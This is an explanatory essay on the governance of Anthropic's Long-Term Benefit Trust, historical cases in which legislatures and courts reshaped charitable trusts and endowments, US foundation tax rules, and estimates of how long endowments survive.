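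The trust can lose its majority when seats are vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that in early October 2026 the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May, and the trustees had not filled the seat. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so for several months the trust's directors could have voted together and still lost.

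Anthropic chose the first five trustees. The trustees serve one-year terms and now choose their own successors. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments but make the final choice themselves. They can request information and resources from the company, which may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no shares in the company.

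Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained in October 2026. Another of the five, Paul Christiano, has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The other trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, was joining, but he was no longer listed as a trustee.

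This turnover matters because the legal documents leave so much to the trustees' judgement. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calls the selection of five people for this job "a gamble of sorts" on their character. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer on AI, concludes that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its current members know a great deal about government, economics and science, but unlike Christiano, none is known mainly for research on AI risk.

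The Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL, explains that Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust chooses most of its board. Such companies do not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on its nominating committee.

### The founders and the employees

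Issuing more stock cannot dilute the Class F share. The founders vote it as a group, and if most of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

Anthropic's directors would then serve three-year terms in three groups, with only one group up for election each year, so an investor who bought most of the Class A shares could not replace all the ordinary directors at once. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. The founders are a powerful counterweight to the trust while they stay, but the trust should become the strongest single force in the company after they leave.

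Employees' Class E shares carry votes on only a few matters, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor.

It makes sense to give employees a say because they know more than any trustee about what the company's models can do and may notice if the trustees make a foolish choice. But many AI company employees own shares, so a decision that lowers the company's value costs them money. If the founders and employees wanted to release a profitable model and the trustees objected, the people who could overrule the trust would be those who stood to gain the most from the release.

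### How the trust can be changed or ended

Morley and colleagues described three ways to make major changes to the trust or its powers in 2023:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees' consent.

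The trust can now elect a majority of the board, so under those terms the second route is no longer available. The third route is the controversial one. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" and planned for the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages, although the strength of the whole commitment depended on them, because persuading 60% of stockholders to abolish a trust is much easier than persuading 95%.

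The company's certificate of incorporation, its basic public charter, later gave the trust more protection than the 2023 accounts suggested. The version in force in October 2026, which loops examined, gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. They could convert the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. But loops inferred that the trust agreement probably still let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

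The trust agreement was not public then, and Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October. Four days later Anthropic filed "the trust and founder agreements" as exhibits to its prospectus, according to Rijo's list of the documents. Anthropic had kept the trust agreement private for more than three years after announcing the trust, and published it when it was seeking money from public investors.

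The prospectus also provides for a future without the trust's special share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as quoted by KSL. Even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. This is weak protection on its own, because those rules only require directors to balance the mission against other interests, and the new holder would choose most of the directors. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

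The share offering has changed the effect of a stockholder supermajority requirement, and how votes are counted can matter as much as the percentage required. If a vote to override the trust counted general voting power, outside investors could never win it alone, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9%. With a threshold of 80%, for example, the founders would need about 60% of the Class A votes as well as their own special share. If the vote instead counted shares owned, the founders' 10% would be too small to stop everyone else from reaching 80%.

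### Flexibility or a way out

Anthropic justifies an override by saying that nobody had tried this structure before. It described the trust as an experiment and admitted that people rarely get such a design right the first time. If the trustees stopped attending meetings or began using their votes to help a competitor, and only they could approve changes, they could keep their seats indefinitely by re-electing one another. An override gives the company a remedy that does not depend on their cooperation.

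When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it left the brand's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 a political dispute over the brand led to boycotts, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months. The fall is weak evidence of what the board cost Unilever, since other news also moves share prices. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members "couldn’t easily be removed", whatever damage they did. Fortune also describes a paper arguing that Anthropic's structure is preferable to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can end the trust.

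Critics answer that a commitment matters only when someone wants to break it. Stockholders have no reason to overrule the trustees while safety and profit do not conflict. They have the strongest reason when the trustees choose caution that would greatly reduce profits, which is also when the public most needs the trust. On this view, a trust that stockholders can amend binds them only while they agree with it. The possibility of an override could also make trustees reluctant to confront the company.

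The critics are right about the incentive, but an override alone does not prove their conclusion. A high threshold could let stockholders remove trustees who had clearly failed while protecting those who had made an unpopular decision. Anthropic accepts much of the critics' reasoning, since it planned to raise the threshold as its technology became more dangerous. The founders' 50.1% also makes it harder for outside investors to attack the trust, but it does little to reassure anyone whose main worry is the founders.

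Formal powers may not settle a serious conflict. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over AI safety, so the episode did not directly test a safety mission. But it showed that directors can have clear legal power to make a decision and still be unable to make it last. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if most of the staff threatened to leave.

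### Who could take the trustees to court

A purpose trust relies on its named enforcers instead of an attorney general. Morley and colleagues report that the agreement names Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. The holding period should keep out speculators who buy shares only to start a lawsuit.

These enforcers have much more reason to sue over too much caution than too little. If the trustees kept blocking a profitable product, Anthropic and its large investors could argue that they were neglecting the duty to balance profit and mission. If the trustees instead approved every director the management liked and never asked about safety, the same enforcers might be content. That failure would mostly harm members of the public, who have no right to enforce the trust.

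A charity that received shares from a founder might care more about the mission than the share price, and might own enough to join a group of enforcers. But two charities that own Anthropic shares have given its chief executive, Dario Amodei, irrevocable proxies to vote them, according to Rijo. A proxy does not transfer ownership, so the charities might still be free to sue, but they seem unlikely to do so after giving him their votes.

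Delaware's Court of Chancery is unlikely to appoint another enforcer. It can do so only if no existing enforcer is able and willing to act, and it would probably consider a functioning company with a large legal department able and willing.

Even a willing enforcer would have trouble proving most complaints. The trustees must see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission, and reasonable people could disagree about almost any decision under that standard. A judge could easily find that a trustee who took a bribe had breached their duty, but it would be much harder to show a breach if the trustees had elected a director who turned out to care too little about safety.

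The attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI have no comparable role in supervising Anthropic's trustees, because the trust is not a charity. They could still sue Anthropic under ordinary laws, as California has sued OpenAI, but the case would be about harm the company had caused, not whether its trustees had kept their promise.

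## What legislatures and governments can do to a trust

Legislatures can rewrite the rules under which courts and attorneys general act. American charities have one famous constitutional protection against this, which comes from the Dartmouth College case. States soon found a way around it, and it has never bound Congress.

### The Dartmouth College case

In about 1754 Eleazar Wheelock, a Connecticut minister, opened a charity school for Native American children on his own land. His agent raised money for it in England, and landowners in western New Hampshire offered land if the school moved there. In 1769 George III granted a charter for Dartmouth College. The charter created a corporation of twelve trustees, who would fill their own vacancies forever.

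In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature renamed Dartmouth College Dartmouth University and raised the number of trustees to 21, with the governor and his council appointing the nine new ones. It also created a board of 25 overseers, mostly state appointees, who could veto the trustees' most important decisions. The old trustees sued for the college's charter, seal and account books, and lost in the state court.

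The trustees won *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) in the US Supreme Court, with one justice dissenting. They relied on the Contract Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids a state to pass any law "impairing the obligation of contracts". Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a state may reorganise its own public institutions as it likes, so the case depended on whether Dartmouth was one of them.

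Marshall found that the college was private. Private donors had supplied all its money. Education concerns the public, but teaching does not make someone a public official. Nor did the charter make the college part of the government, since it only gave the college the legal capacity to hold property and outlive its members. The state argued that the people of New Hampshire were the true beneficiaries, because the charter mentioned the good of the province. Marshall answered that the donors had wanted to spread Christianity and learning, and had chosen the site partly for the free land.

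Marshall had more difficulty with the objection that it was unclear whose contract the state had broken, since the donors had given their money away, no student had a legal right to a place, and the trustees had no personal stake in the funds. He answered that the corporation had taken over the donors' rights and would distribute their money "as they would themselves have distributed it, had they been immortal". The donors had also bargained for a particular way of running the college, so the state broke the contract by taking control, even though the money would still have paid for education. Marshall conceded that the changes might have improved the college.

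This is the strongest legal form of the bargain between founders and the public. Marshall also relied on the argument about incentives, writing that nobody would found a college if they expected the legislature to decide how to use its funds. Yet he called donors' hope that their charity would serve their chosen purpose for ever "perhaps, delusive".

The state's lawyers made an early argument against dead-hand control. They feared that trustees who owed their positions to a king would keep choosing successors with the same outlook. Marshall replied that educated trustees would probably choose educated successors, and that public opinion would correct them if they did not. The ruling gave the public no way to enforce that prediction.

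### How states recovered the power

Justice Joseph Story, who agreed with the result, pointed out that legislatures could avoid it by reserving the power to change a charter when they granted one. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, states took up the suggestion so quickly that charters no legislature could alter never became common. Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA*, a legal commentary, explains that this satisfies the Contract Clause because the reserved power becomes one of the contract's terms, so a state that uses it is not breaking the contract.

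Pennsylvania merged Jefferson College and Washington College but at first let some teaching continue in each town. In 1869 the legislature provided for moving everything to one place, and trustees and people who had bought scholarships objected. The US Supreme Court upheld the change in the *Pennsylvania College Cases* (1871) because the state constitution let the legislature alter or annul any charter granted after 1857 if it thought the charter harmful to citizens.

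*Reserved Police Power*, an encyclopedia article, says that a state using its reserved power must not violate vested rights, such as a corporation's ownership of property it already has. According to the article, the Supreme Court never explained why it struck down some laws under this test and upheld others. A law that changes how a charity chooses directors is therefore more likely to be upheld than one that takes the charity's money.

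Delaware reserves a general power to amend its corporation law, and this reservation is part of every company's charter. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations. The state's legislature could therefore change the rules on special shares that elect directors, and those companies could not easily rely on *Dartmouth College*. The main restraint on the legislature is self-interest, since businesses choose Delaware for its predictable law.

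A trust created by a deed needs no charter, so the state has no grant in which to reserve a power to change the terms later. Marshall suggested that trustees managing Wheelock's fund without a charter would also have been free from legislative control. But the Contract Clause is weaker now than in his day. In *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that automatically removed a divorced spouse as the beneficiary of a life insurance policy, even on policies older than the law.

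Under the modern test, a judge first asks whether a law substantially impairs a contract and, if it does, whether the law is a reasonable way to pursue a significant public purpose. The Minnesota law survived the first stage, partly because most divorced people would want the change and anyone who didn't could file a form to put the former spouse's name back. A founder who has died can't reverse a change to a charitable trust that way, so a challenge on behalf of the trust would be stronger than the one over the insurance policy. A state could still win at the second stage if it acted in response to a serious danger from AI.

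States also change the laws governing existing trusts with little resistance, as Pennsylvania did after the Hershey dispute and Delaware did for purpose trusts in 2025. Such laws leave a trust's purpose in place but alter the duties and procedures around it, which can affect the result as much as changing the purpose would.

### Congress and the duty to pay compensation

The Contract Clause begins with the words "No State", so it does not bind Congress. Marshall's opinion protecting Dartmouth's charter depended on that clause. He accepted that the British Parliament could have annulled the charter, although everyone would have thought it treacherous, and that New Hampshire could have done the same before the U.S. Constitution took effect, subject only to the state's own constitution.

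Congress must instead obey the Fifth Amendment, which requires due process of law and forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The compensation rule now also binds the states. For a charity, the trustee or charitable corporation would normally bring the claim as legal owner. *Dartmouth College* supports their standing, since it let trustees defend rights in which they had no personal interest. People who hoped to benefit from the charity would usually lack standing. An attorney general might sue over a federal seizure, but if the state itself took the property, the same office would probably be defending the state.

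Compensation usually means the market value of what the government takes. If Congress nationalised an AI company in which a medical research trust held shares worth $50 billion, the trust would receive about $50 billion and could go on funding research. A trust set up to keep the company under cautious management would also receive the money, but would have no way of achieving its aim.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be in an even worse position, because its one share has no claim on profits. The trustees could argue that control of a company worth more than a trillion dollars is extremely valuable. The government could answer that the share has little market value, because it pays no income and the trustees may not use it for their own gain. If a court agreed with the government, Congress could end the trust's power for very little compensation.

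A government can also weaken a trust's share without taking it. For example, Congress could require a federal agency to approve every director of a leading AI company. Courts rarely order compensation for regulation that leaves the owner in possession, so the trust might keep its share but lose much of its influence and receive no compensation.

### A church corporation that Congress dissolved

Congress used its powers against a religious charity in Utah, then a federal territory. Utah's legislature had chartered the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints as a corporation in the 1850s. In 1862 Congress banned polygamy in the territories and barred religious and charitable corporations there from holding more than $50,000 of real estate, with an exception for existing rights. The church continued to teach polygamy, although a court later found that at most 20% of its marriageable members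 practised it.

In 1887 Congress annulled the charter and dissolved the corporation. The church could keep its places of worship, clergy houses and burial grounds, but the government was to sell the land the church forfeited and give the proceeds to Utah's public schools. The government put the church's total property at about $3 million. Members of the church later estimated that the court's receiver, an official who looks after disputed property, held assets worth about $750,000, not counting the main temple site. These assets included 30,158 sheep and $237,666 in cash.

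Church leaders had tried to put the property out of reach. Individuals held some of the land for the church under secret trusts, and on 28 February 1887, nine days after the Act's official date, the church's trustee transferred its money and other movable property to local church bodies. The judges treated the secretly held land as the church's own and dismissed the transfer as an evasion of the law.

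The US Supreme Court upheld the 1887 Act by six votes to three in *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints* (1890). The church had argued, as Dartmouth's trustees had, that its charter was a contract. Justice Joseph Bradley replied that Congress had kept the power to reject any law passed by Utah's legislature, so it could have repealed the charter from the start.

Bradley then explained what became of the property. When a business corporation dissolves, its shareholders own whatever remains after it has paid its debts. A charity has no shareholders, so its movable property passes to the government, and its land normally returns to whoever granted it. The United States had originally owned most of the church's land. But unless a separate forfeiture applied, the government had to put the charity's property to a lawful charitable use close to the old one.

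Bradley supported this with the history of cy-près, beginning with a Roman case from the third century. A man had left a city money for annual games in his memory, but such games were illegal. The jurist Modestinus advised against returning the money to the heirs and suggested finding a lawful way to preserve the man's memory.

Bradley also held that American legislatures had inherited the royal power to redirect illegal charitable gifts. The Massachusetts judges in the Jackson case had doubted that such a power could exist in a republic, but Bradley thought it necessary for protecting people who cannot protect themselves, including the beneficiaries of charities. He wrote that property given to charity becomes "in a measure public property", whereas Marshall had insisted that a gift for education stayed private. A court that starts from Bradley's premise will find it much easier to let a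 legislature redirect a trust.

His American examples only partly support seizing the Utah church's property. In Vermont, a royal charter had set aside land for the Church of England in a town that had no such church, and the legislature gave the rents to schools. In New Jersey, trustees of a school for poor girls no longer needed their building after free public schools opened, and the legislature let them sell it and give the money to a home for orphans. The Vermont land had no owner able to claim it, and the New Jersey trustees had agreed to the change, whereas the Utah church had many members who wanted its property back.

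Chief Justice Melville Fuller dissented. He thought Congress could suppress polygamy with criminal laws but had no power to confiscate property on the ground that its owners had broken those laws. He also thought cy-près could not justify the result. Courts use it to interpret a gift, and if the church's purpose was as wicked as the majority believed, the judges could hardly look for a similar one to replace it.

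The church eventually got the money back. In September 1890 its president publicly advised members to stop entering into illegal marriages. In *United States v. Mormon Church* (1893), Fuller describes what followed in the courts and Congress. In 1892 Utah's highest territorial court ordered a trustee to use the fund for poor members of the church and for its houses of worship, and the federal government appealed. In October 1893 Congress settled the matter by returning the movable property to the church's leaders, to pay its debts, help poor members, educate their children and maintain places of worship where nobody taught that polygamy was right.

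*The Church Escheat Case*, a Utah newspaper report, reproduces the court order that carried this out. The church received about $440,000, along with furniture and shares in a telegraph company. Congress returned the real estate in 1896, the year Utah became a state, and another newspaper report, *Gets Executive Approval*, records President Cleveland's signature. The church had lost in court and recovered its property by giving up the practice Congress objected to.

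The case is an imprecise guide to what Congress could do today. Congress had unusually broad power over a territory, and according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints*, lawyers now regard the 1887 Act as a violation of the First Amendment's protection of religious freedom. An AI trust without a religious purpose would not have that defence. However, Congress has no general power to cancel state charters, so it would need to rely on another power, such as taxation or regulating interstate commerce.

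### Endowments without a constitutional shield

England's Parliament faced no constitutional limit when it abolished chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the souls of their founders. An Act of 1545 let Henry VIII, who needed money for war, take them over during his lifetime. He died in January 1547 before making much use of it. Later that year, under Edward VI, a second Act dissolved more than two thousand chantries and similar foundations on the ground that prayers for the dead were superstitious.

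The government promised in the 1547 Act that the property would support schools, universities and the poor. Some grammar schools named after Edward VI date from this period, but the Crown sold much of the land to pay for its wars. Many chantry priests had also taught local children, so some towns lost a school as well as the prayers. A charitable purpose had become unlawful because the state changed its religion, and the promise to use the money for similar causes gave little protection once the government needed cash.

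In the Endowed Schools Act of 1869, Parliament gave three commissioners power to rewrite the trusts of old grammar schools without first proving that the trusts' purposes had failed. One commissioner was Arthur Hobhouse, a critic of donors' control over property after their death. The Act told the commissioners to extend the benefit of endowments to girls as far as they conveniently could. With the governing body's consent, they could also redirect to education old funds meant for gifts to the poor, marriage payments or freeing captives.

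The Act protected recent founders by requiring commissioners to get the governing body's consent before interfering with an endowment less than 50 years old, the lower end of the period Mill had suggested. Either House of Parliament could also reject a scheme. Although Parliament had the legal power to remake every school, the commissioners' plans angered so many trustees and supporters of the Church of England that a new government abolished the commission in 1874 and gave its powers to the Charity Commission.

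Muslim endowments lost much more in the twentieth century. Kuran's account of the waqf explains why rulers had tolerated these endowments. In Egypt, for example, that tolerance ended after the revolution of 1952, when the new government abolished waqfs that benefited families. In 1953 it put most charitable waqfs under a ministry that could spend their income on purposes other than the founders'. A 1957 law transferred charitable farmland to the land reform authorities in exchange for government bonds, so the value of the endowments' compensation depended on the government that had taken their land.

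An Ottoman sultan put major waqfs under a central ministry in 1826, and the Turkish republic replaced the ministry with a state directorate in 1924. Foundations belonging to Christian and Jewish minorities had to list their property in 1936. In 1974 Turkey's highest court of appeal treated those lists as the limit of what the foundations could own, and the authorities then took buildings acquired after 1936. A Greek school's foundation that could not get a remedy in Turkey got one from the European Court of Human Rights, which found in 2007 that Turkey had violated its property rights. In 2011 the government issued a decree allowing the return of many confiscated properties.

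India's Waqf (Amendment) Act 2025 is a less drastic intervention, and judges are still reviewing it. Under the older law, land could become a waqf through long religious use, without a signed deed. The Act ended this for new waqfs and gave government officers a large role in deciding whether disputed land belonged to the state. It also required anyone creating a waqf to show that they had practised Islam for at least five years, and allowed non-Muslims to join the boards that supervise waqfs. Critics argued that it discriminated against Muslims.

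On 15 September 2025, Chief Justice Gavai and another judge of India's Supreme Court gave an interim ruling on the Waqf (Amendment) Act. Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Waqf (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) reports that they refused to suspend the whole Act because judges should do that only in "rare and exceptional cases". They did suspend the five-year rule until states had a procedure for applying it, and they stopped officers from settling disputes over government land themselves. They did not restore recognition of waqfs created by use alone.

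The judges also limited the number of non-Muslim members. According to International IDEA (2025), an organisation that studies democracy, the Act would have allowed up to twelve on the 22-member federal board, and the court reduced this to four. It reduced the maximum on the 11-member state boards from seven to three. The ruling was provisional, and according to Supreme Today, a legal news site, the ruling does not decide whether the Act is valid.

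Administrative rules may affect more endowments than the Act's disputed clauses do. The Act requires every waqf to register its property on a government website. Guru Legal's *Digital Registration, Judicial Deference, and the Constitutional Stakes* discusses the court's later refusal to extend the deadline. A rich endowment can hire a lawyer, but an old graveyard with a volunteer caretaker and no papers may struggle to register.

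Governments can also take over a foundation by using a clause in its deed. In 1908 one of Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin's airships burned in a storm, and Germans donated more than six million marks so that he could continue his work. He used the money to set up the Zeppelin Foundation. Under its deed, the foundation's property would go to the town of Friedrichshafen for charitable use if the foundation could no longer pursue its purpose of promoting airships.

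The Second World War ruined the airship business and left Friedrichshafen under French occupation. In 1947 the authorities dissolved the independent foundation and transferred its property to the town. Through that property the town came to control ZF, which grew into one of the world's largest makers of car parts. One of the count's great-grandsons later sued to restore the foundation.

The transfer was lawful only if the original purpose had really failed, and a foundation that owned engineering companies might have returned to aviation. The town could fairly say that it was the founder's second choice. The clause naming the town gave the authorities a respectable reason to act when few people could oppose them. A founder who names a government body to receive an AI trust's assets if the trust's purpose fails gives that government a reason to declare that the purpose has failed.

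### Rules on payouts and company ownership

An American legislature can use tax law to change how a trust operates without amending its deed. Congress did so in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, partly because it believed that rich families were using charitable foundations to keep control of their companies. The Act's rules apply to private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company. They also cover most charitable trusts whose donors received a tax deduction, even if the trust never applied for tax exemption.

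The Act required foundations to include these rules in their governing documents, and nearly every state passed a law that inserted them automatically. A trust whose founder had died in 1930 acquired new terms in 1969 or soon afterwards, without anyone having to prove that the original terms had become impracticable.

Congress later set the required payout at about 5% of a foundation's investment assets each year. A trust with $100 billion of AI shares that pay no dividends would have to spend roughly $5 billion a year. Without other money, it would have to sell shares or give them to other charities. If it gave up 5% of its remaining shares every year, it would have less than half of them after 14 years, 36% after 20 years and 8% after 50. The fund may still grow in value if the share price rises fast enough, but it would hold fewer votes each year.

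The ownership rule works faster. A private foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Insiders, whom the law calls disqualified persons, include major donors, the foundation's managers and their close relatives. If an AI company's founder keeps 12% of the votes, the foundation may hold only 8%, and if the founder keeps 20% or more, the foundation may usually hold almost none. A foundation that holds too much pays an annual tax of 10% of the excess and, if it still does not sell, a further tax of 200% of the excess.

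Several exceptions matter for an AI trust.

- A foundation can always hold up to 2% of the voting stock and up to 2% of the total value of all the company's shares, whatever its insiders own.
- The combined limit rises to 35% if unrelated people have effective control of the company.
- A foundation that receives shares as a gift or under a will has five years to sell the excess, and the tax authority can allow another five for an unusually large or complicated holding.
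- Nonvoting shares are exempt if the insiders together hold no more than 20% of the votes.
- A foundation can own all of a company's voting stock if it did not buy the shares and the company gives all its profits to charity. Congress added this exception in 2018 to help the food company Newman's Own.

The last exception requires the company to run independently of the founder's family and to pay its net operating income, less a reasonable reserve, to the foundation soon after each year ends. It would suit a mature business with steady profits. The foundation must also own all the votes, so an AI company that sells shares to outside investors to pay for computing power could not use the exception.

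The exception for nonvoting shares would let a trust receive part of an AI company's profits but not control the company. A founder who wants the trust to do both needs a different legal form. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would be too large for a private foundation even before counting its insiders' shares, so it can keep the stake only as long as it remains a public charity. Anthropic's trust avoids the rules because it is a purpose trust without charitable status.

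Neither exemption is guaranteed to last. In 2006 Congress extended the ownership rule to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants, and to some charities that exist to support others. It could also extend the rule to public charities that control large AI companies. Congress would probably allow time for sales, as it did in 1969, when it gave some foundations ten years or more to sell existing holdings. A forced sale of a large stake could still depress the share price and pass control of the company to whichever investors were ready to buy.

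### Taxes on endowments

Congress can also tax a charity's investment income each year. In 2017 it imposed a 1.4% tax on the investment income of the richest private universities. The budget law of July 2025 raised the rate for those with the largest endowments per student, for tax years beginning after 2025, but by much less than the House of Representatives had proposed.

| Endowment per student | Rate from 2017 | House bill of 2025 | Final law of 2025 |
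|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| $750,000 to $1.25 million | 1.4% | 7% | 4% |
| $1.25 million to $2 million | 1.4% | 14% | 4% |
| More than $2 million | 1.4% | 21% | 8% |

The final law exempted universities with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students, up from 500 under the old rules. A university can reduce its rate by admitting more students, but an AI trust has no comparable way to appear less wealthy.

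The House bill also included a higher tax on private foundations, which pay 1.39% of their investment income. The rate would have risen with size, reaching 10% for foundations with at least $5 billion in assets. The Senate removed the proposal, and the final law left the foundation tax unchanged. An AI trust could easily be large enough for the 10% rate, and a future Congress looking for revenue could reuse the House proposal.

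Constitutional protections for property offer little help against the tax, because courts do not normally treat a tax as a taking. *Dartmouth College* does not help either, because the tax is federal and does not change the charity's charter.

The difference between these rates is large for a perpetual trust. Suppose a private foundation has $100 billion, earns 7% a year in taxable income and pays out 5% of its assets. Its first-year tax would be about $97 million at the current rate and $700 million at the rejected rate. With 2% inflation, after a century the fund would have about 91% of its original buying power at the current rate and 50% at the rejected rate.

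## How long endowments have lasted

Saving money in a fund for a century makes sense only if the yearly risk of losing the fund is low. There is little evidence on that risk, and most of it comes from one economist's rough estimate, a Danish study of companies, and two trusts that Benjamin Franklin created in his will.

### Body, money and purpose

How many endowments have survived depends on what survival means. An organisation may still exist after losing its money, or it may keep its name and money but use them for something the founder never wanted.

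Some medieval religious orders kept their property after losing their purpose. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell describes orders whose early members took vows of poverty seriously but whose successors had palaces two hundred years later. Reformers then founded new branches to return to a simple life, but the money stayed with the old order.

ScotsCare, a charity for poor Scots in London, celebrated its 400th anniversary in 2011. It still has its funds and its stated purpose, but it may now have more money than it needs to help the poor Scots in the city. Trammell notes that we can't be sure whether the founder cared about Scots in particular or was responding to an obvious problem of the time. If the founder was responding to a problem of the time, the charity may have drifted from the founder's intent by continuing to serve only Scots.

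Trammell lists the Rockefeller Foundation among the foundations that seem to have kept to their missions, while others praise it for drifting. Both can be right because its stated mission, the well-being of mankind, is broad enough to cover almost any change.

Counting surviving organisations also treats some successes as failures. The Olin Foundation spent all its money and closed because its founder wanted it to. Farrer's National Fund no longer exists either, but its money went towards the national debt.

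### A constant yearly risk

The simplest way to estimate a fund's lifespan from its yearly risk of failure is to assume that the risk never changes. If that risk is *h*, the fund's chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

| Yearly risk | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 2% | 0.004% |

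If a fund has a 1% chance of ending each year, it lasts 100 years on average, but only just over a third of funds reach that age. Half are gone after 69 years, and a few very old ones raise the average.

Trammell's own estimate for the combined rate of seizure and drift from the founder's values is 0.5% a year, which he called "very tentative". He based it on a quick look at institutions founded over the past thousand years, mostly in the last few hundred, that had fairly clear values and were meant to last. He reckoned they tended to last about 200 years before drifting. He left out family trusts, which had done badly, because a large philanthropic fund would not resemble one. That reason is fair, but excluding a group with a poor record also lowers the estimate. He gave no list of institutions or dates of failure that others could check.

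The essay *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* reaches about the same number by a different method. It starts from an estimate that nations have a 0.5% chance of ceasing to exist each year, and suggests that institutions designed to last might do about as well. A reader replied that many countries and institutions have lasted for centuries only by changing their values completely. The Catholic Church, for example, promotes quite different things now than in the 11th century.

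The reply is a good one, and it means the two estimates support each other less than they appear to. The figure for nations measures whether a body still exists, while Trammell's is meant to include whether it has kept its values. The risks also add up. If a fund faced independent 0.5% annual risks of being dissolved, losing its money and abandoning its purpose, it would have a 61% chance of avoiding any given one for a century, but a 22% chance of avoiding all three.

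### Danger that comes in bursts

The formula applies the same risk of loss to every year, but an endowment can be safe for generations and then lose everything in a few months, along with most similar endowments, as England's chantries did in 1547.

Suppose a country has 1,000 endowments, and each one independently has a 1% chance of failing every year. After a century, the number left will probably be close to 366. Now suppose instead that the only danger is a revolution, which has a 1% chance of happening each year and would destroy every endowment. The average number left is still about 366, but there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 survive and a 63% chance that none do.

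A revolution can end all of a country's endowments at once, so one country's record is a single observation of that risk, however many endowments it includes. A country that escaped revolution might have 1,000 endowments and no failures, but that would not show that there was no risk. Similarly, the disappearance of thousands of waqfs in one country is weaker evidence of a high yearly risk than the number suggests.

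Dividing the money among ten trusts in the same country would protect it against a dishonest trustee but not against a revolution. Putting half of it in a second country, with an independent 1% annual risk, would raise the chance of something surviving the century from 37% to about 60%, but it would also raise the chance of losing at least half.

When the rate is uncertain, a fund's chance of lasting is higher than the average rate would suggest. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2% a year. The fund's chance of lasting 200 years is 37% at the lower rate and 2% at the higher one, which averages to 19%. Using the average rate of 1.25% would give only 8%. Trammell makes a similar argument for waiting, which is that an unknown rate might turn out to be very low, and a fund would then be worth a great deal.

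An endowment's size may also affect its chance of surviving. Wiblin and colleagues suggest that a huge endowment would attract people who wanted to take it over, and that it could split in two whenever it grew too large. Trammell thought the risk might grow with the fund, but he also noted that a rich fund can pay for better legal protection, and he did not know which effect was stronger. He recalled that waqfs had come to own roughly a tenth to a third of the economy in places such as Egypt and the Ottoman Empire before governments took them. He also mentioned a failed British proposal to make charitable trusts pay out 5% a year, and thought such rules would become more likely if the trusts owned a large share of the economy. A trust holding hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares may therefore face a different level of risk from an old almshouse.

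Trammell also speculated that advanced AI could reduce the risk by making property rights more secure and helping institutions stay faithful to their original values, though this idea can't be tested using historical rates.

### The endowments nobody remembers

Any list of old charities makes endowments look safer than they are, because those that failed early often left nothing behind. The survivors are easier to find because they hold anniversaries, keep archives and own buildings that people can visit.

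If founders had created 10,000 endowments in the year 1500 and each had a 1% chance of failing every year, about 50 would still exist today. Someone who studied only those 50 might conclude that endowments last for five centuries, although 99.5% of them had disappeared. Trammell's sample probably has some of this bias, because he chose institutions that seemed relevant, and forgotten ones are hard to include.

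The same bias affects estimates of how fast a fund will grow. Wiblin notes that people often estimate long-run returns from stock markets that still exist and forget those that were wiped out, such as Russia's. A calculation that combines American stock returns with the lifespans of famous foundations overestimates both how fast a fund will grow and how long it will last.

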